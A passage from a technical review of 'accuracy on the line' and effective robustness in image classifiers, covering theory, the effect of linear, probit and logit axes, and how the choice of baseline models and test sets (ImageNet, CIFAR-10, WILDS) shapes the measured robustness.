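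In the team's simulation of this case, 490 noisy inputs had variance 0.5 and 10 quiet inputs had variance 0.005. The shift added 0.125 to each variance, multiplying it by 1.25 for the noisy inputs and by 26 for the quiet ones. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy would fall to about 87% if it used only noisy inputs, and to about 60% if it used only quiet ones. Ridge regularisation, which penalises large weights, discourages reliance on a few quiet inputs, and the most strongly regularised models did best on the shifted data. If the shift instead multiplies all of Σ by a constant, the ratio is the same for every θ and the accuracies fall on a line again.

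### Testing the covariance explanation

The third departure gives a prediction that is easy to test on real images. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so the covariance of natural images is far from uniform. Adding isotropic Gaussian noise, which is independent and equally strong in every pixel, changes the shape of that covariance, while adding noise with the same covariance as the images only rescales it.

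Miller and colleagues corrupted the CIFAR-10 test set with isotropic noise and with covariance-matched noise, at similar strength, and evaluated the same collection of models on each. The line accounted for 44% of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy with isotropic noise (R² = 0.44) and 93% with covariance-matched noise (R² = 0.93). The covariance of the noise, which the theory had identified in advance as important, therefore also matters for networks well outside the theory's assumptions. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though it comes from one kind of noise on one dataset. The team also found that corruptions generally gave straighter trends on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and had no explanation for this.

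Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested the same condition on the features that feed into a deep classifier's last layer. That layer is linear, so the theory could apply to its inputs. The team compared the features of clean CIFAR-10 images with those of images under Gaussian noise, before and after test-time adaptation. This technique adjusts a trained model using the unlabelled shifted data, for example by recomputing batch normalisation's means and variances.

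Before adaptation, ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy poorly, with an R² of at most 0.4. The cosine similarity between clean and noisy features averaged 0.69 for the class means and 0.75 for the covariances. Recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics raised these similarities to 0.99 and 0.97, and R² to 0.99. The shift was then almost a pure change of scale, as the theory requires. The theory also predicts the slope, α/γ, from the measured changes in scale. It predicted 0.751, and the fitted slope was 0.758. Across checkpoints saved during training, the match was looser, with a predicted slope of 0.782 and a fitted slope of 0.838.

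This is a stricter test than the noise experiment because it checks a number, not just the presence of a line. However, it goes beyond the setting of the theorem, which concerns many classifiers sharing one set of features, whereas each network has its own. The networks fall on a common line only if their values of α/γ are similar, and across architectures these values had a standard deviation of 0.075. Models that follow a line are also not necessarily robust. Under one type of noise on ImageNet, the adapted models followed a line closely but still lost about 40 points.

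### Similar models and close distributions

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from the observation that image classifiers tend to get the same images right. They don't assume Gaussian data or linear classifiers. They measure this overlap with the **dominance probability** of a pair of models, which is the share of examples that the less accurate model gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong.

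Take 100 pictures, a model F with 70% accuracy and a model G with 80%. The accuracies alone leave the dominance probability open.

| Relation between F and G | Both right | Only F right | Only G right | Both wrong | Dominance probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G is right wherever F is | 70 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Mostly the same mistakes | 65 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 0.05 |
| Independent mistakes | 56 | 14 | 24 | 6 | 0.14 |

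Mania and Sra measured this on ImageNet for 66 models with accuracies from 21% to 83%. The dominance probability was below 0.09 for every pair and below 0.05 for 76% of pairs. They call a set of models ordered if all the dominance probabilities are zero, which means that each model correctly classifies every example that a weaker one does.

Models can be ordered without their accuracies falling on a line. Suppose three ordered models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. Only the weakest model misclassifies one tenth of the pictures, and only the strongest correctly classifies another tenth. If the shifted data contain 40% of the first kind of picture and none of the second, the OOD accuracies could be 50%, 90% and 90%. The middle model would then be 20 points above the line through the other two.

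A second condition rules this out. For any three models, consider the groups of pictures that some but not all of them get right. If a group makes up a share p of the ID data, its share q of the shifted data must satisfy

(1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ ≤ q ≤ (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂.

Mania and Sra call two distributions close when this holds for small values of the four constants. The condition does not involve images that all three models get right or all get wrong. If the number of these images changes, the three OOD accuracies rise or fall together, so accuracy can fall a long way while the linear relationship still holds.

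Together, the two conditions limit how much the trend can bend. Among ordered models, each step up in ID accuracy corresponds to a group of pictures that only the stronger models get right. The slope of that step is roughly q/p, the factor by which the group grew or shrank. If all such groups change by similar factors, all the steps have similar slopes.

For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the condition holds for every group with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008. With these constants, if three ordered models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the middle model must lie within 5.5 points of the line through the other two. If the models made independent mistakes, the same constants would allow a deviation of at least 16.3 points. With dominance probabilities of up to 0.05, close to those of the ImageNet models, the limit is 8.4 points.

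These guarantees are much looser than the observed trend. Over the full range of the 66 models, the formula for ordered models allows deviations of about 11 points from the best line, but the largest observed deviation was 4.4 points, or about 1 point after a probit transformation. The theory therefore explains why ImageNetV2 accuracies cannot scatter widely, but not why an effective robustness of 2 points is so rare. On CIFAR-10.1, some rare groups grew so much that covering them all requires a δ₂ of 1.7, which makes the guarantee weak. The models there still lie close to a line, so the conditions are sufficient but evidently not necessary. Mania and Sra also leave open why models are so similar, and whether the training data or the kinds of model are responsible.

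### Later theory

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, proved that OOD error is an exact linear function of ID error as a simplified neural network widens. The network's first layer has fixed random weights, and training fits only the last layer. The inputs are Gaussian, and the shift changes their covariance. The result requires more features than training examples and no regularisation. It concerns squared error, not accuracy, so it does not directly give a β for classifiers.

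The result adds an intercept to the line in the Gaussian theorem and gives it a slope above 1 for hard shifts and below 1 for easy ones. It also shows that the trend can survive a change in the shape of the covariance. The trend probably survives here because these networks differ only in width, while the classifiers that Miller and colleagues compared also differed in regularisation. With regularisation, the line of Tripuraneni and colleagues becomes approximate. Whether a trend exists therefore depends on the models being compared as well as on the two test sets.

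*Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (2022) covers a wider range of training methods, but the relationship it establishes between ID and OOD error need not be linear. For linear models in very high dimensions, under the shifts it considers, two models with equal ID error also have equal OOD error, regardless of the loss function, the strength of regularisation, the number of training examples or the amount of label noise. This is enough to define β.

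Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, studied how much pairs of models disagree on the same inputs. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, and earlier experiments had found that it follows the same line as accuracy, so it can be used to estimate the baseline for an unlabelled test set. Lee and colleagues proved that the two lines can have the same slope but different intercepts in a random-feature setting like that of Tripuraneni and colleagues. A baseline estimated from disagreement could therefore be too high or too low for every model at once.

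*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows, in theory and in experiments, that ID and OOD accuracy can be negatively correlated when the training data combines wrong labels with nuisance features (inputs irrelevant to the task). A fitted β would then predict lower OOD accuracy for classifiers with higher ID accuracy, so a model could gain effective robustness by improving its ID accuracy while its OOD accuracy stayed the same.

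### What a model above the line must be doing

In the Gaussian setting, a model above the line has weights that point slightly towards the shift. If it was trained only on ID data, this can happen only by chance, and in high dimensions chance alignment has little effect. A sizeable ρ therefore means that the model got information about the shift from another source, such as broader pretraining data. When the covariance changes shape, a model may also be above the line because it relies less than others on the inputs where noise grows most. A general preference for small weights can produce this without any information about the particular shift.

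When the monotonic theory's assumptions hold, a new loss function or more ID data cannot raise a model above the curve, however much it improves the model's accuracy.

In Mania and Sra's account, a model above the line must be right about different pictures than a model on the line with the same ID accuracy. On ID data, each model gets equally many pictures right that the other gets wrong. If the model above the line is 10 points more accurate on the shifted data, then at least 10% of the shifted pictures must be ones that it gets right and the other gets wrong. Either such pictures became much more common under the shift, or the two models' predictions already differed a great deal on ID data. Mania and Sra guessed that CLIP differs from earlier models in this way but did not test it. Andreassen and colleagues have since measured dominance probabilities for pretrained models.

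None of this yet identifies a property that can be measured on ID data to find robust models. Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues looked for one across CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models in *Models Out Of Line* (2022). Their candidates included ID accuracy, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how smoothly predictions change as one image's frequency content gradually changes into another's. Some of the frequency measures explained the robustness of CLIP-based models much better than ID accuracy did, but no measure was consistently best.

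Even ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy well on only some shifts. The team tested CIFAR-10 networks after removing many of their weights by one of three methods. When the pictures were brightened, the average R² for the three methods ranged from 0.89 to 0.97. Under Gaussian noise it ranged from 0.10 to 0.47, and the average slope for one method was negative.

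## How the choice of axis scaling changes the result

ρ depends on the shape of the baseline function β, which depends on the axes used to fit the line. Linear axes leave the accuracies unchanged, while probit and logit axes stretch both ends of the range. A straight line on one kind of axis is usually a curve on the others, so the same baseline models can give three different expected accuracies for a new model.

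### Fits on linear, probit and logit axes

Accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so, as Miller and colleagues note, a linear trend in plain accuracies can hold only over a limited range. For example, the line Recht and colleagues gave for their remade CIFAR-10 test set predicts a negative accuracy for any model that scores below 43% on the original. The logit and the probit both map the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, so a line fitted on either scale always converts back to a possible accuracy.

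Andreassen and colleagues fitted the same models on all three scales and compared R². The table also shows roughly how many accuracy points a typical model misses the line by, calculated as 15 × √(1 − R²), assuming the models' OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Scale | R², CIFAR-10 | Typical miss (points) | R², ImageNet | Typical miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.981 | 2.1 | 0.984 | 1.9 |
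| Probit | 0.996 | 0.9 | 0.995 | 1.1 |
| Logit | 0.998 | 0.7 | 0.996 | 0.9 |

Miller and colleagues made the same comparison with their own testbed. On both ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.2, R² was 0.98 on linear axes and rounded to 1.0 on probit and logit axes.

An R² of 0.98 would count as excellent for most purposes, but small differences in fit matter here because ρ is the part of a model's accuracy that the line leaves unexplained. On ImageNet, switching from linear to logit axes cuts the unexplained share of the variance from 1.6% to 0.4%, which halves the typical prediction error. That is a large change, since a ρ of 1 or 2 percentage points is already unusual. Expressing the change in percentage points is only approximate, because R² on probit and logit axes describes variation in transformed accuracies. It would be fairer to convert each line's predictions back to percentages and compare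 the errors there.

The errors on linear axes are also systematic. The true trend is curved, so models at the ends of the range tend to fall on the same side of the straight line. In the ImageNet remake, two old models both scored above it. AlexNet scored 44.0% on the new pictures. The line for plain accuracies predicts 42.5%, and the logit line of Andreassen and colleagues predicts 43.8%. Fisher vectors scored 24.1%, and the two lines predict 18.8% and 25.8%, so their ρ is +5.3 on linear axes and −1.7 on logit axes. The logit line may fit better partly because Andreassen and colleagues added several low-accuracy models to the published results.

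The evidence for preferring the logit to the probit is much weaker. Their R² values on ImageNet differ by 0.001, which could be mostly rounding. The Gaussian theory supports the probit, but the logit fits slightly better on both datasets. Miller and colleagues use probit axes in most of their plots and logit axes for the natural shifts of ImageNet.

The logit and probit scales fit about equally well because they are almost proportional over much of the range. The logit of an accuracy is 1.6 times its probit at 60%, 1.7 times at 90% and 2.0 times at 99%. Multiplying a scale by a constant does not change which points lie on a straight line, so the choice of scale matters only where their ratio changes, mainly at very high and very low accuracies.

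### Extending the line beyond the baseline models

Suppose that a baseline consists of only two models, with ImageNet accuracies of 40% and 75%, and that both lie exactly on the ImageNetV2 logit line used in the earlier worked example. Their ImageNetV2 accuracies are then 29.7% and 62.8%. Someone draws a line through the two models on each scale and extends it to a new model with 90% on ImageNet:

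- **Linear.** The slope is (62.8 − 29.7)/(75 − 40) = 0.947. The expected accuracy is 62.8 + 0.947 × 15 = 77.0%.
- **Probit.** The ID accuracies become −0.253 and 0.674, and the OOD accuracies become −0.534 and 0.327, so the slope is 0.928. The probit of 90% is 1.282, which gives 0.327 + 0.928 × (1.282 − 0.674) = 0.890, or 81.3%.
- **Logit.** The ID accuracies become −0.405 and 1.099, and the OOD accuracies become −0.864 and 0.524, so the slope is 0.9225. The logit of 90% is 2.197, which gives 0.524 + 0.9225 × (2.197 − 1.099) = 1.537, or 82.3%.

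If the new model scores 80% on ImageNetV2, its ρ is +3.0 on linear axes, −1.3 on probit axes and −2.3 on logit axes, so it looks robust only on linear axes. If it scores 82%, the values are +5.0, +0.7 and −0.3. The sign of ρ then differs between probit and logit axes, even though those two scales fit real data almost equally well.

The next table compares the three lines at other accuracies.

| ID accuracy (%) | Expected, linear (%) | Expected, probit (%) | Expected, logit (%) |
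|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 48.6 | 47.4 | 47.1 |
| 90 | 77.0 | 81.3 | 82.3 |
| 95 | 81.7 | 89.0 | 90.3 |

The lines are never more than about 1.5 points apart between the two baseline models, but they are more than 8 points apart at 95%. All three pass exactly through both baseline models, so R² is 1 on every scale and can't be used to choose between them. A larger baseline would provide some evidence, because it would begin to show the trend's curvature. But that evidence would come from the range where the lines nearly agree, and the prediction is outside that range.

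This is a practical problem because the models of most interest are often more accurate than any baseline model. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), for example, has 88.3% accuracy on ImageNet. None of the standard models that Taori and colleagues used for their baseline reaches 85%, so EfficientNet-L2's expected accuracy is an extrapolation. For illustration, lines through two models on the same ImageNetV2 trend, with ID accuracies of 60% and 83%, give a model with 88.3% ID accuracy an expected ImageNetV2 accuracy of 78.5% on linear axes, 79.6% on probit axes and 79.8% on logit axes. Replacing logit axes with linear ones would therefore raise EfficientNet-L2's ρ by more than its published value of +1.1.

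Extending the fitted line to lower accuracies has had mixed success. Miller and colleagues added several classical methods, such as random forests and nearest neighbours, to the ImageNet testbed. These are far less accurate than the neural networks used to fit the line. The methods fell close to the line on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust, but not on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A or single frames from YTBB-Robust. The researchers had no explanation for the difference.

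The choice of scale can also change ρ within the accuracy range of the baseline models. *Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that flips a biased coin for each picture to choose which of two models to use. Its accuracy on any test set is a weighted average of theirs, so on linear axes it lies exactly on the line between them. Mixing the 40% and 75% models above to reach 60% on ImageNet gives 48.6% on ImageNetV2. The mixture has a ρ of zero on linear axes, +1.2 on probit axes and +1.5 on logit axes, although flipping a coin does nothing to help it cope with new pictures. A ρ of this size can therefore result entirely from the baseline's curvature.

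### Points, logits and ratios

Even with the same β, the size of ρ depends on the unit used for accuracy. The same issue arises in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018), which compares 16 networks across 12 image datasets of differing difficulty. A one-point gain does not mean the same thing at 50% accuracy as at 99%, so the paper converts accuracies to logits, where adding a fixed amount always multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor.

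A model with an expected accuracy of 50% that scores 52% has a ρ of +2 points, and so does a model with an expected accuracy of 95% that scores 97%.

| Expected → actual accuracy | ρ (points) | Difference in logits | Difference in probits | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 52% | +2 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 4% |
| 95% → 97% | +2 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 40% |

The second difference is more than six times as large as the first in logits and almost five times as large in probits. Points are the natural unit for counting how many more pictures a model will label correctly, which is 20 out of every 1,000 for both models. Logits are better for comparing progress on test sets of different difficulty, because the last few errors are usually the hardest to remove.

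Averaging ρ over several shifts can reverse a ranking, depending on the unit. Suppose that ordinary models score 50% on one shifted test set and 95% on another. Model P scores 54% and 95%, and model Q scores 50% and 97%. P has the higher average ρ in percentage points (+2 against +1), but in logits Q's average is more than three times P's (0.27 against 0.08). Average accuracy also depends on the scale. A model that scores 30% on one test set and 90% on another has a mean accuracy of 60%, but averaging the logits and converting back gives 66%.

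Using the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy sets another baseline, a straight line through the origin of the linear plot, because it treats OOD accuracy as if it should be a fixed fraction of ID accuracy. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) shows how much this can matter by scoring the same networks both ways. The study trained small image networks to copy the attention maps of a pretrained "teacher" network, which record how the teacher combines information from different parts of a picture. For comparison, other networks started from the teacher's weights and were fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

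Across the 15 networks that copied attention maps, the ratio rose with the length of training, with a correlation of +0.978. Ponnock then fitted a probit line for each of four shifted test sets and averaged each network's distances from the lines. This average correlated negatively with training length, between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on the baseline models. Longer training had raised both ID and OOD accuracy, and the OOD gain was large enough to increase the ratio but smaller than the probit trend predicted from the ID gain. Fine-tuning also came out ahead by the ratio in all three of the study's paired runs, but behind by distance from the probit line in two of them.

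The negative correlation is not a reliable estimate of the effect of longer training. Ponnock calculated it after the main analysis and warns that the baseline's ID accuracies, which run only from 82.5% to 89.3%, cover too narrow a range to determine a line well. Ponnock draws the study's main conclusions from comparisons between networks with nearly equal ID accuracy, which largely avoid this problem. Two models with the same ID accuracy have the same expected OOD accuracy on any scale, so the difference between their values of ρ equals the difference between their OOD accuracies.

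### Trends that stay bent on every scale

The bend in the ImageNet-A trend, which Taori and colleagues call a "knee", separates models near chance (0.5%) from models that gain at least eight points of OOD accuracy for each point of ID accuracy. The bend arises because ImageNet-A includes only pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and weaker models rarely classify those pictures correctly.

No rescaling that preserves the order of accuracies, including the logit and the probit, can straighten this trend. Rescaling changes how steep a trend is, but models with equal OOD accuracy still have equal values afterwards, so the flat stretch stays flat while the steep one keeps rising. Taori and colleagues instead fitted each side of the knee separately, which gives a usable β, and Miller and colleagues adopted the same method.

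Values of ρ above the knee still need wide error bars. ImageNet has 10,000 test images for the 200 classes, so an ID accuracy of 90% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 points. Expected ImageNet-A accuracy rises eight points for each point of ID accuracy in this range, so that margin becomes nearly 5 points. Below the knee, the logit scale exaggerates tiny differences. A model that improves from 0.5% to 1% gets only about 38 more of the 7,500 images right, but the step in logits is as large as from 50% to 67%. The specific ResNet-50 used to filter the images should score zero, which has no logit.

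The position of the knee depends on the model used for filtering, so it does not mark a general threshold in the ability to handle unfamiliar pictures. Taori and colleagues point to a similar case in language, Swag, a test of commonsense inference whose questions were also filtered against existing models. When Swag was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later BERT, a new language model, reached 86%.

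Liang and colleagues found smoother curves under subpopulation shift, in which the same groups of pictures appear in different proportions. A majority group made up 90% of the training data and a minority group 10%, while the OOD test set contained equal shares of each. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets, varying the architecture, training time and other settings. Plotting accuracy on the minority group against accuracy on the majority group gave a crescent, which they call a "moon shape".

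Three of the datasets contained a spurious correlation, which is a link between the label and something irrelevant to it. For example, most cats might appear indoors and most dogs outdoors, so a classifier that relies on the background does well on typical pictures but badly on a dog in a living room. The trend remained curved on probit axes for these three datasets, but became straight for the other three, where the minority group was merely rare.

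A controlled experiment supports the view that the spurious correlation causes the curve. Liang and colleagues trained models to classify pictures of birds, planes, horses and cars as air or land. They varied how strongly this label correlated with whether the picture showed an animal or a vehicle, while keeping the number of pictures, the size of each class and the split between animals and vehicles fixed. The trend curved more as the correlation got stronger.

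An invented example shows how such a curve affects ρ. ID accuracy is 0.9 times majority accuracy plus 0.1 times minority accuracy, and OOD accuracy is the unweighted average of the two.

| Model | Majority group (%) | Minority group (%) | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80 | 50 | 77.0 | 65.0 |
| Middling | 90 | 45 | 85.5 | 67.5 |
| Strong | 97 | 70 | 94.3 | 83.5 |

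Between the weak model and the middling one, accuracy rises on the majority group but falls on the minority group, and OOD accuracy hardly improves. Between the middling model and the strong one, accuracy rises on both groups. On probit axes, the slope is 0.2 for the first step and 1.0 for the second. A probit line through the weak and strong models predicts an OOD accuracy of 72.9% for the middling one. This gives the middling model an effective robustness ρ of −5.4, even though it could be an ordinary model on the curve.

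Liang and colleagues warn that a linear trend can overestimate OOD accuracy when spurious correlations are present. This happens to the middling model, but the direction of the error depends on where the baseline models lie. A line through the weak and middling models would underestimate the strong model's OOD accuracy and give it a positive ρ. Fitting a curve would avoid both errors, but it would require enough baseline models to establish the curve's shape, and extending a curve beyond those models is at least as risky as extending a line.

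The trend can also bend near chance accuracy, because the accuracies of weak models level off there while a line on logit or probit axes may continue below it. The simplest precaution is to leave out the weakest models. For FMoW-WILDS, a satellite-image task with 62 classes, Miller and colleagues dropped every model with less than 10% ID accuracy, and the fit to the remaining models had an R² of at least 0.98.

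With only two classes, chance accuracy is 50%, which is the middle of the logit and probit scales, where they stretch accuracies least. Camelyon17-WILDS is a two-class task in which models classify whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and its OOD images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, Miller and colleagues found OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%. Rescaling the axes cannot put these models on one line, because models with the same ID accuracy stay in the same vertical column of the plot on any scale. Even a curved β would mispredict the OOD accuracy of ordinary models by tens of points, so a large ρ on this test set would not indicate unusual robustness.

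## Which models set the baseline: evidence from large testbeds

The axes determine what shape the baseline function β can take, and the baseline models determine its height and slope. Fitting the line to a different collection of models can therefore change a classifier's ρ.

### The standard models of the ImageNet testbed

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They fitted the baseline β to 78 standard models, leaving out 86 models that used a robustness technique and 30 trained on substantially more data than ImageNet's training set. Including these models in the fit would have shifted the line towards them and reduced their effective robustness ρ.

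How much the choice of baseline models matters depends on the shift. On ImageNetV2, the 30 extra-data models have an average ρ of about +0.6 points, and adding them to the 78 baseline models would raise the line by less than 0.2 points on average. Fitting the line to those 30 alone would bring their average ρ to roughly zero, however well they cope with the shift. The choice matters more on ImageNet-R, where Taori and colleagues report a ρ of up to 29.1 for models with extra data. A network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two ways of distorting training images, has a ρ of 11.2 there.

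Deciding which models are standard takes some judgement. The team counted EfficientNets trained with AutoAugment, an automatically chosen mix of image distortions, as standard. It counted CutMix, Cutout and mixup, which blends pairs of images, as robustness techniques. Moving the seven models that use these three techniques into the baseline would lower the ImageNetV2 line by less than 0.1 points on average.

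The published counts for the three categories add up to only 194. The paper's model list labels 88 models as standard, including eight ResNet-50s trained on subsets of ImageNet. Anyone refitting the line therefore has to decide which of the 88 to use.

### How well the line fits on different shifts

Miller and colleagues built a larger testbed to find out how widely the linear trend holds. They trained more than 3,000 models on CIFAR-10 and three datasets from WILDS, a collection of tasks with real-world shifts, and ran about 100,000 evaluations of the models and their training checkpoints. The CIFAR-10 models include neural networks and classical methods such as ridge regression, support vector machines and nearest neighbours. Nearest-neighbour classifiers follow the same line from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 as ResNets, even though the two are very different kinds of model. For the natural shifts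 of ImageNet, the team kept the earlier rule of fitting the line only to standard networks.

In the table below, the rows for ObjectNet and the two video sets, which use single frames, come from Taori and colleagues' testbed, and the rest come from Miller and colleagues' testbed. The last column is √(1 − R²), the typical distance from the line as a share of the spread in the models' transformed OOD scores.

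| ID data → shifted test set | Models | R² | Typical miss (share of spread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet → ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 → CINIC-10 (same classes, pictures from ImageNet) | 949 | 0.991 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10 → artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 | 0.10 |
| FMoW-WILDS, satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 | 0.13 |
| YCB-Objects, estimating an object's pose against new textures | 39 | 0.975 | 0.16 |
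| ImageNet → ObjectNet | 78 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 78 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 → changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 | 0.24 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet → YTBB-Robust | 78 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 | 0.68 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS, tissue from a new hospital | – | 0.40 | 0.77 |

Taori and colleagues suggest that the fit on YTBB-Robust is loose because its categories match ImageNet's poorly and because the video test sets are small. The mismatch probably matters more, because ImageNet-Vid-Robust has fewer than half as many images and still gives an R² of 0.95.

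When the fit is looser, ordinary models routinely have larger values of ρ. A ρ of 2 points that would be remarkable on ImageNetV2 could be ordinary scatter on YTBB-Robust.

### Changes that move a model along the line

A baseline would be hard to use if every training decision shifted it. Miller and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10.2 with a ridge classifier, a random-feature model and a ResNet, which represent low, middling and high accuracy. They changed one group of settings at a time:

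- **Model and optimiser settings.** These included the strength of regularisation, the number of random features (from 1 to 16,384), and the ResNet's depth and learning rate.
- **Training length.** They evaluated each ResNet after every one of 350 epochs, or passes through the training data.
- **Amount of training data.** They drew random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 images from the 50,000 in the training set.

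Each change could alter accuracy greatly, but the models stayed on the line the team had already fitted, with an R² of 0.99 in all three experiments. The same held for CINIC-10, artificial fog and FMoW-WILDS. On FMoW-WILDS, R² was above 0.99 for average accuracy and above 0.91 for accuracy in the worst-scoring region of the world.

Taori and colleagues ran a similar check on ImageNetV2. They trained some networks on 1/2 to 1/32 of ImageNet's training images and others on 500, 250 or 125 of its classes. Reducing the training data in these ways changed the networks' accuracy but not their effective robustness.

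These results let researchers fill gaps in a baseline with little computation. Zero-shot CLIP models in the testbed have an ImageNet accuracy of about 60%, which is low for a modern network. Only six of the 80 standard models listed by Taori and colleagues score below 65%. Training a ResNet-50 on 1/32 of ImageNet takes about 40,000 images and, for the same number of epochs, 1/32 of the computation. Saving checkpoints during an ordinary training run takes even less. Miller and colleagues added many ResNets to the ImageNet testbed this way, varying the training length and the subset of images.

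The shortcut depends on choosing the images at random. A subset chosen by content, such as only outdoor photographs, has a different distribution, and a model trained on it might not follow the same line. The experiments also didn't include training sets larger than the original. Taori and colleagues note that extra data might improve robustness only once a dataset is large enough for ID accuracy to be nearly saturated.

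### Camelyon17, where no usable line appears

On Camelyon17-WILDS, the tumour-detection task, the strength of the trend depends on the training method. Miller and colleagues tried several ways to find the cause of the scatter.

| Training method | R², single runs | R², averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, until convergence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Stopped early, using ID validation data | – | 0.77 |
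| Stopped early, using a separate set of OOD data | – | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| With random colour changes | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging ten runs of each model barely changes the first result, so random variation between runs can't explain the scatter. The colour changes imitate differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue. Models trained with them fit a line well, but all have fairly high ID accuracy, and it is unclear whether weaker models would follow the same line. Using this line as the baseline would also change the meaning of zero effective robustness, which would then describe a model that already uses a technique aimed at this shift.

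Part of the problem may be that the 85,054 patches in the OOD set come from only ten slides of tissue, and patches from one slide resemble each other. To test this explanation, the team trained CIFAR-10 models to tell airplanes from cats and evaluated them on test sets made by repeatedly distorting a limited number of original pictures. R² was 0.66 when the test sets contained very few distinct pictures and 0.94 when they contained a hundred or more per class. Repetition in the training set lowered R² much less, to 0.89 with only two distinct training pictures per class.

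If the same thing happens with tissue slides, error bars that treat every patch as independent are far too narrow. Training more models would not help much, because they would all be evaluated on the same ten slides.

### Two lines on iWildCam

In iWildCam-WILDS, models identify the animal species in photographs from automatic cameras, and the OOD photographs come from cameras absent from the training set. Because many species are rare, Miller and colleagues use macro F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 score for a species combines the share of its photographs that the model labels correctly with how often the model is right when it predicts that species. Macro F1 averages these scores over all species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

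The team trained ten architectures from scratch and also fine-tuned versions pretrained on ImageNet. The pretrained models scored higher on both test sets and followed a different line from the models trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ImageNet's varied photographs helps a network handle new viewpoints, and therefore images from new cameras.

Suppose, for example, that at an ID score of 40%, the line for models trained from scratch predicts an OOD score of 25% and the line for pretrained models predicts 30%. A fine-tuned network with that ID score and an OOD score of 30% has a ρ of +5 percentage points against the first line and zero against the second. The +5 is the benefit associated with pretraining, and the zero means that the network does about as well on new cameras as other pretrained networks with the same ID score.

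Weight decay, a training setting that shrinks a network's weights, raises the same problem within the pretrained group. Fine-tuned models with weight decay tend to lie above the line for those without it. A researcher who fitted the baseline only to models without weight decay could mistake a routine setting for a robustness technique. The higher ρ would also be a poor reason to use weight decay, because the models with the best ID and OOD scores were trained without it.

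Models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or FMoW-WILDS fall on the same line as models trained from scratch, so pretraining does not always create a second line. The satellite images in FMoW-WILDS are all taken from directly above, so learning to handle new viewpoints may be of little use there. Whether pretrained models can be included in a baseline therefore needs to be checked for each shift. The trend also depends on the ID test set. An earlier version of iWildCam with different ID photographs gave a much weaker trend.

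The line for models trained from scratch is also uncertain. With 63 models and an R² of 0.536, the 95% margin of error on its slope is about 23% of the slope. The corresponding margin for ImageNetV2 is less than 1%. Both margins are calculated as if the models were independent, so they are too small.

### Weak models, extrapolation and near-duplicates

In a least-squares fit, models far from the average ID accuracy have the most influence on the slope. The usual measure of this influence is leverage. For a model with transformed ID accuracy x in a baseline of n models, it is

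h = 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average over the baseline and the sum runs over all its members.

Among the 80 standard ImageNet models with published accuracies, AlexNet (56.5%) has about nine times the leverage of an ordinary ResNet-50 (76.1%). The six models below 65% account for nearly half of the sum in the formula. If all six scored 5 points higher on ImageNetV2, the refitted line would be flatter. This would lower the expected accuracy of EfficientNet-L2, at the opposite end of the plot, by about 1.4 points. Its ρ would rise from +1.1 to about +2.5, even though the model had not changed.

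This is a minor problem on ImageNetV2, where weak and strong models follow the same trend, but a larger one on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and YTBB-Robust, where they do not. Fitting the line with and without the weakest models would show how much a given ρ depends on them.

Weak models can also make a fit look better than it is. R² compares the scatter around the line with the total spread in OOD accuracy, and including models with a wider range of accuracies increases that spread. If a fit to models with the ID accuracies of these 80 had an R² of 0.83, removing the six weakest would lower it to about 0.72, even if the others stayed the same distance from the line.

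The fitted line is least certain far from the models' average ID accuracy. For the same 80 models, the standard error of the expected accuracy, in logits, is almost three times as large at 88.3% ID accuracy as at the average of about 76%. On ImageNetV2 the error is still small because the models lie close to the line.

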